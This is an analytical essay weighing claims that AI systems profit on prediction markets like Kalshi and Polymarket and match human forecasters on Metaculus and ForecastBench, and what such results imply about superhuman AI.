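The accounts of what happened also differ. In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, Agarwal (2026) identifies the trader as Theo Summer, co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, and gives the final sum as roughly $1.9 million. Elsewhere in his article, Alexander says Preseen claimed to have multiplied its money by 100,000, nearly twice what these figures imply. Agarwal writes that Summer made the money before Preseen was a company, but doesn't say how much of the trading an AI did. Agarwal led the first investment in Preseen, so he has a financial interest in its reputation.

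Neither account says whether Summer deposited more money after the first $35. If he later added $10,000, the total gain would be about 200-fold.

There is better evidence that Preseen's system forecasts well, because Metaculus scored its forecasts. Agarwal reports that it finished first of 164 in a tournament for AI systems in autumn 2025 and third of 1,283 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which was open to people and AI systems. It then won a finance tournament against human competitors, but Astral Codex Ten put it in 40th place partway through the summer Metaculus Cup. These contests test forecasting but not whether a trader could have bought contracts at a good price.

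The profit wouldn't have required any remarkable forecasts. Alexander suggests that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person might spend hours finding one good bet and be able to stake only a few thousand dollars on it. At 300 markets a week for 30 weeks, a $2 million profit is about $220 per market, or 7% of a $3,000 stake. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the gain because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and competitors with similar systems had arrived. This suggests that the profits came from neglected markets with poor prices, and not from an ability to beat the price of a busy market.

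Alexander also reports that FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one whose returns are designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. The claim is hard to assess without the dates and the amount invested. The stock market is also the wrong comparison for such a portfolio, because if shares fell by 20%, a portfolio that gained 5% would have beaten the market by 25 percentage points.

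FutureSearch had reportedly beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. In its February article on forecasting Kalshi markets, the company published 153 forecasts but no profit figures, and said it planned to test them with play money.

### Profits that don't come from better forecasts

A trader can make money with very little forecasting by being fast. If news breaks or a price moves elsewhere, a program can buy at the old price before other people react. *Trading bot turns $313 into $438,000 on Polymarket in a month* (2026) describes an account called 0x8dxd that made about 1,400 times its starting sum. Even if the figures are correct, they aren't evidence that a language model can forecast well, because a trading bot can follow simple rules.

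Traders can also profit when two contracts on the same event have different prices. FutureSearch's list includes two Kalshi contracts on whether the US would take control of any part of Greenland before 2027, one priced at 41% and the other at 15%. If the rules were identical, a trader could buy No on the first for 59 cents and Yes on the second for 15 cents. Exactly one of them would pay $1, so the trader would make 26 cents before costs whatever happened. A gap that large probably means the rules differed or nobody could trade at those prices. Smaller gaps between exchanges can be real opportunities, and a program can check thousands of markets for them.

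Traders can also earn money by supplying liquidity, which means posting offers for others to accept. Someone who buys at 48 cents and sells at 52 cents makes 4 cents without needing an opinion about the event, although they can lose money if the price moves before the second trade. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten notes that Polymarket also lets people fund rewards for traders who post offers close to the current price.

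Some profits come from inside information. Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 for insider trading, as Roberts reported in *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading* (2026). ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* describes criminal charges against a US service member accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An AI that copies the trades of suspicious accounts could profit from such information without having access to it.

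Companies that sell forecasting systems sometimes report profits from simulated bets. Lightning Rod Labs found that its Foresight-32B model made a profit in the live Polymarket test mentioned earlier, although its Brier score of 0.199 was worse than the market's 0.170. The simulation bet whenever the model's forecast differed from the market price by more than the model's calibration error. The company seems to have calculated that error from the same questions after they settled, so a trader couldn't have followed the rule at the time.

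In Built This Week's podcast *We built an AI trading bot for prediction markets* (2026), a developer reports that his bot won 66% of its trades but lost money after fees. This can easily happen because, at an average price of 65 cents, a trader paying Kalshi's earlier fee would have to win 66.6% of the time to break even.

### Records that would settle the claims

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so outsiders can check an account's whole history. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* (Abrams, 2026) examined an account whose winning Senate bets had attracted suspicion, and found that its other trades suggested explanations besides inside information. But an account's public history doesn't show who or what made the decisions, or whether the owner has lost money in other accounts.

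Kalshi doesn't publish each account's trades, so outsiders have to rely on records from the trader or the exchange. *Why almost everyone loses except a few sharks on prediction markets*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by The Currency, describes John Pederson, a former restaurant cook who turned about $2,000 into $41,000. The Journal checked the records, which confirm that he reached $41,000. He made most of it on sport, with a strategy he had developed with the help of AI, but the AI didn't trade on its own.

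According to a profile on NeuronFeed, Preseen reports a high all-time ranking on Kalshi. A ranking could support the claim of a large profit, but not the claim that it began with $35. To test that claim and find out what produced the profit, an independent auditor would need:

- every deposit and withdrawal, including those in accounts that lost money
- every order, with its time, price and size, including orders that nobody accepted
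- whether each trade accepted an existing offer or came from one the trader had posted
- the AI's forecast before each trade, and any changes a person made to it
- prices on other exchanges at the same moment

The orders and outside prices would show how much of the profit came from speed, price differences and supplying liquidity. The forecasts would show whether the AI was more accurate than the market.

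An even simpler test would be to announce a new account with a few thousand dollars in it before trading begins. Nobody could have picked that account because of its past success, so a 20-fold gain would be strong evidence of a real advantage. The starting sum would also be small enough to trade in thin markets. If several companies did this, they would all need to publish their results, including the accounts that failed.

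## What the results say about superhuman AI

An audited trading record could show that an AI system makes money, but not that it forecasts better than people. "Better than people" can mean better than the average member of the public, individual professionals, a team of professionals, or the market price. AI systems have met some of these standards but not others.

### Which people AI has caught up with

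Leading models had passed the public on ForecastBench by October 2025. Bastani and colleagues reported that the median public forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. However, those models were given the market price. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives later scores on the Brier Index, where guessing scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. Members of the public average 62.8, while language models without special tuning score just over 61. The untuned models probably were not given the market price, which would explain why they are still slightly behind the public.

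The best specialised AI systems score 68.8 and superforecasters score 68.9. A reader of Bastani and colleagues' post called it unfair to compare a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters. Cassi's system partly avoids this disadvantage by combining several models.

Metaculus ranks individuals as well as teams, and its tournaments include AI forecasting systems, called bots. Wilson reports that four of its ten professionals scored higher than every bot in summer 2026. In the spring, nine of the ten had done so. Luck affects these ranks, but the best bots now seem to forecast about as well as a typical professional on Metaculus.

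An AI system could beat some market prices before it could beat a team of professional forecasters. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have beaten the market on interest-rate decisions, and the price in a thin market may reflect a single careless bet.

### Metaculus's bots against its professionals

The contests between teams are better evidence than the individual rankings. Bots and professionals answer the same questions before the outcomes are known, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. For yes-or-no questions, the bot team's score is the difference between its log score and the professionals', multiplied by 100. A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome an 80% chance, the bots typically gave it about 66%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would typically have given it 79%.

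The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The last one is an estimate based on the published p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
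| July to December 2025 | No comparison | |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots made no clear progress over the first four seasons. Almost all of the improvement came in the break between the 2025 and 2026 contests, when Metaculus ran a tournament for bots but did not compare them with professionals. The 19-point improvement is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. But the table doesn't show whether the bots improved gradually or suddenly, or give a reliable rate of progress.

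The questions also changed from season to season. The typical swing in score from one question to the next fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 18 in spring 2026. This was probably because the two teams' forecasts had become much more alike, although more predictable questions would also have reduced the swing.

The summer result is the closest so far but less precise than the spring one. Its p-value is 0.935, but the interval includes a lead of about six points for either team. The change since spring has a p-value of 0.784, so it is not evidence of further progress.

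Only a team of the best bots nearly tied with the professionals. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger.

### Does beating the price show superhuman judgement?

An AI system that beat market prices over thousands of questions would show superhuman judgement only if its lead came from judgement rather than luck or some other advantage, and if the prices were as good as the best human forecasts.

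No system has done clearly better on ForecastBench than luck could explain, based on the 527 entries Dominus tested against the market. The reported trading profits, if accurate, are harder to attribute to luck, but most seem to have come from neglected markets.

In those markets, the price may be much worse than the best human forecast. Suppose the price in one of them is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, an AI system by 9, and a professional who hasn't traded there by 8. The AI system beats the price by 0.0019 in Brier score but trails the professional by 0.0017.

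Professionals may stay away from a market because the profit isn't worth their time. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and is worth 60 cents, but only 400 are on sale. The expected profit from buying them all is $40. A person who needs three hours of research makes about $13 an hour. If an AI system does the research with $8 of computing, the expected profit is $32, and the system can repeat the process in hundreds of other markets.

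The $8 figure is realistic. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he paid FutureSearch that much to estimate the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody will know for years whether these estimates are good, but the AI systems seem to have reproduced an expert's judgement at a much lower cost.

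Speed and judgement are partly linked, however. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. He writes that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic published by Ethiopia's electoral board. De Neufville works with Preseen, but his argument is plausible, because a system that reads more of the evidence can forecast more accurately even if its judgement about each piece is ordinary.

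Researchers can test how much speed matters by giving people enough time to do their own research. In Metaculus's contests, the best bots are about as accurate as the professional team, so there is better evidence so far that AI can match professionals' accuracy at a lower cost than that it has superior judgement.

### Does failing to beat the price show a lack of it?

A model that doesn't beat the market could still have superhuman judgement. The price may leave no room for improvement, the test may be too small to detect a lead, or the price may reflect more than human judgement.

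Even a perfect forecaster, who knew each event's true chance but not its outcome, could beat the price only by the square of the price's error. The table shows how quickly this maximum shrinks, assuming that the price implies a 50% chance and a bookmaker offers odds of 1.90 on both sides. The sample sizes are those needed to detect the edge 80% of the time.

| Error in the price | Largest possible Brier edge | Questions needed to detect it | Best expected return at odds of 1.90 |
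|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | about 130 | 33% |
| 10 points | 0.01 | about 590 | 14% |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | about 2,450 | 4.5% |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | about 15,400 | −1.2% |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | about 61,800 | −3.1% |

Halving the error in the price cuts the largest possible edge by three quarters. When the price is within about 2.6 points of the truth, a perfect forecaster can't make money at these odds.

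Some of the gap between a forecaster's score and a perfect score may be due to chance, so the gap doesn't show how much the forecaster could improve. The superforecasters' 68.9 on the Brier Index corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. If every event had a true chance of either 11% or 89%, someone who knew those chances exactly would score about the same, and the remaining 31 points on the index would be due entirely to chance.

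The true chance also depends on what information is available. Suppose the market puts the chance of a home win at 50% for a large group of matches, and half of them turn out to be home wins. If an overlooked injury report separates the matches into those with a 40% chance and those with a 60% chance, a forecaster who reads the report can still beat the market's Brier score by 0.01. So a limit on what people can predict from the evidence they normally read may not apply to a system that reads far more.

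Existing results give some idea of how much room there is to improve on market prices. A forecaster's expected lead over the price can't exceed the price's average squared error. The superforecasters' lead of 0.017 on ForecastBench would imply that those prices were typically wrong by at least 13 percentage points. The improvement of 0.005 from averaging the AIA Forecaster with the market would imply errors of at least 7 percentage points. Both leads are uncertain, but they suggest that some political and economic prices can be improved. Closing football odds may leave much less room for improvement.

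A test can also be too small to detect superhuman skill. Suppose each of the 104 World Cup matches is a yes-or-no question with a price of 50%, and every price is wrong by 3 points. A perfect forecaster would pass a 5% significance test in only about 9% of tournaments, and a forecaster with no edge would pass in 5%, so failure would be almost no evidence against superhuman skill. If the prices were wrong by 10 points, the perfect forecaster would still pass only 27% of the time.

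Doing much worse than the market price is more informative than failing to beat it. A forecaster who can see the price can match it by copying, even when there is no room to improve on it. The KellyBench agents saw the odds but gave the outcomes they bet on worse probabilities than the market did. The unpredictability of football can't explain this, because a forecaster with good judgement would have recognised when to trust the odds. However, these results are from older models and don't show whether newer ones make the same mistake.

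### When AI systems set the price

Market prices may no longer reflect human judgement alone. The founder with the $2 million claim told Alexander that similar AI systems now compete with his. If such systems correct many prices, a new model that fails to beat the market may have failed only to beat other AI systems.

If prices are typically wrong by 10 percentage points and an AI system by 6, the system's expected Brier edge is 0.0064. Once similar systems trade and the prices are also wrong by only 6 points, that edge falls to zero. A newer system that is wrong by 5 points then has an edge of only 0.0011, about a sixth of the older system's original edge, even though it forecasts more accurately.

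An AI model's shrinking lead over the market could mean that the model is getting worse at forecasting, that other AI systems have caught up, or that human traders have improved. Researchers can't tell which from the lead alone. It is also unclear how much of the trading on Kalshi and Polymarket is now done by AI systems.

AI traders don't necessarily make prices more accurate. Some systems use the market price in their forecasts, so their trades may add little independent information. Cassi, for example, compares its forecast with the market price and, if they differ substantially, lets a language model revise the forecast. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. But if many traders used systems like this, they could reinforce an error in the price instead of correcting it.

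Good Judgment gives an example from 2023 of a price that moved too far. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, traders in interest-rate futures swung strongly towards betting that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. An AI system that relied on market prices would probably have made the same mistake as the traders.

Comparing AI with people instead of market prices only partly solves the problem, because people use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. To measure how AI compares with unaided people, researchers would need a group of professionals to forecast without AI or market prices. A second group with access to both would show whether people still add anything to the best AI systems.

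### Projected dates and actual results

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in ForecastBench scores to estimate when AI would match superforecasters. They revised the estimate in January 2026. The table compares both projections with what the Forecasting Research Institute later announced.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection from October 2025 | June 2026 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
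| Projection from January 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Announced result | May 2026 | July 2026, one named system slightly ahead | July 2026, parity "likely" |

The October projection had AI models matching superforecasters overall later than on either type of question alone. This may be because different models led on the two types, so no single model was on course to match superforecasters on both.

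The central dates were close to the announcements, but the uncertainty was large. The 95% interval for overall parity ran from December 2025 to January 2028 in the first projection and from January 2026 to November 2027 in the second. At the projected improvement of 0.016 in Brier score per year, a model that reached parity four months early would be only about 0.005 ahead of the trend, and the comparison with superforecasters is too imprecise to detect a difference that small.

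The October trend behind the researchers' projection came from language models with basic prompts, but the systems that reached parity had search tools and other additions. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that such additions improve results about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Parity may therefore have come early because of better software around the models, and models with basic prompts may still be short of parity.

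In a separate projection in May 2026, Metaculus estimated that bots using a single prompt would beat its professionals around June 2027. Nine months earlier would be September 2026, which fits the near-tie between the professionals and the best specialised bots that summer. The agreement is only rough, because the projection compared individual models with professionals, while the contest compared teams.

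These projections did much better than some expert opinions. Bastani and colleagues contrast the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one to two years and now looks much closer. According to Good Judgment, the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench by 2028.

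But a trend line's success on one benchmark doesn't show that trend lines will work elsewhere. Someone who extended the trend in Metaculus scores in mid-2025 would have predicted little or no progress, just before the bots caught up. A useful projection needs a steady trend, a human score on the same scale and a reason to expect the trend to continue, and many abilities have no such record.

Good general forecasters also may not forecast AI well. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, human and AI superforecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In November, an Anthropic mathematician posted a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Claude.

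One surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, but Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who extended trends in AI capabilities predicted the technology well but politics badly. The best way to predict when AI will surpass people at a task may therefore be to track its progress on that task rather than ask the best general forecasters.

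### Football and mathematics

AI's results in mathematics in late 2026 look very different from its results in football. In October, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems whose solutions were known to fit within 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty expert reviewers graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, a system built around it, solved nine. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

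The Anthropic mathematician posted the Riemann hypothesis proof a month later. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that the proof extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, and that people working without AI announced a proof of that version on the same day. The proof made with AI was therefore not beyond what people can do alone, but it is still a much more striking achievement than matching a bookmaker's odds.

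Some of the contrast may come from the age of the models, since none of the football studies tested GPT-6. But greater ability also helps less in forecasting football than in mathematics. A mathematician can keep working on a proof until every step is correct, which settles the question, but a football forecaster can study a match for another week and still not know whether a shot will hit the post. If closing odds are typically wrong by 3 percentage points, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would beat them by only 0.0009 in Brier score. A newer model that reasons far better might therefore forecast football almost no better than an older one.

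Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a simpler example of the problem. Two players who know the game will always draw, whether they are ordinary adults or chess grandmasters. A draw shows that a player has learned noughts and crosses, but it is almost no evidence of how well they play chess. A loss is more informative because it reveals a mistake that a strong player should not make.

A model that ties with football odds has matched a good forecast, perhaps by reading it, so the tie doesn't show whether the model's reasoning is ordinary or exceptional. Mathematical ability is also a poor guide to how well a model will forecast and bet, because a model that can prove theorems may still use unreliable news, misjudge an injury or bet too much.

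### Market tests as an early sign of general ability

The best argument for treating forecasting as an early sign of superhuman AI is that it draws on many abilities at once. Bastani and colleagues say it involves gathering data, reasoning about causes, thinking in probabilities and combining information, and they call it a valuable proxy for general intelligence. Models also can't memorise the answers in a live test.

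Metaculus's results support this argument. In its first four seasons, a bot's performance depended most on its underlying model. Simple bots built on leading models reached the top five, and better prompts could not raise a weaker model to the same level. The general-purpose models improved by about 0.9 points a month, so forecasting scores seem to rise with general ability, without special training in forecasting.

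The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think people are already close to the limit set by chance, which they call "irreducible error". If AI systems clearly and repeatedly beat teams of professionals on such questions, this prediction would be wrong. People might then also be further from the limit in other complicated tasks, such as business strategy.

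The best argument against treating forecasting results as a sign of superhuman AI is that the sign may come late or never. In autumn 2026, AI systems were solving research problems in mathematics, although the latest contest with Metaculus's professional forecasters had been too close to call. Someone who watched only forecasting contests would have had little warning of the mathematical results. Further progress can also go unnoticed if even the best possible forecasts would score only slightly better, or if AI traders help set the market prices that AI systems are tested against.

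Forecasting skill may not transfer even to closely related questions. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had probably improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. If skill at ordinary forecasts doesn't fully transfer to conditional ones, that skill is weak evidence about abilities that have even less in common with forecasting.

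Alexander suggests that the next year or two will show whether AI stops at the level of the best human forecasters or goes far beyond it. He thinks a halt might mean that the human level is special and that AI would also level off there in persuasion and research. That conclusion doesn't follow, because AI could stop improving at forecasting simply because the remaining errors are luck. A large, lasting lead over professionals would be much harder to explain away, especially if the AI systems had no access to market prices and the professionals had ample time for research.
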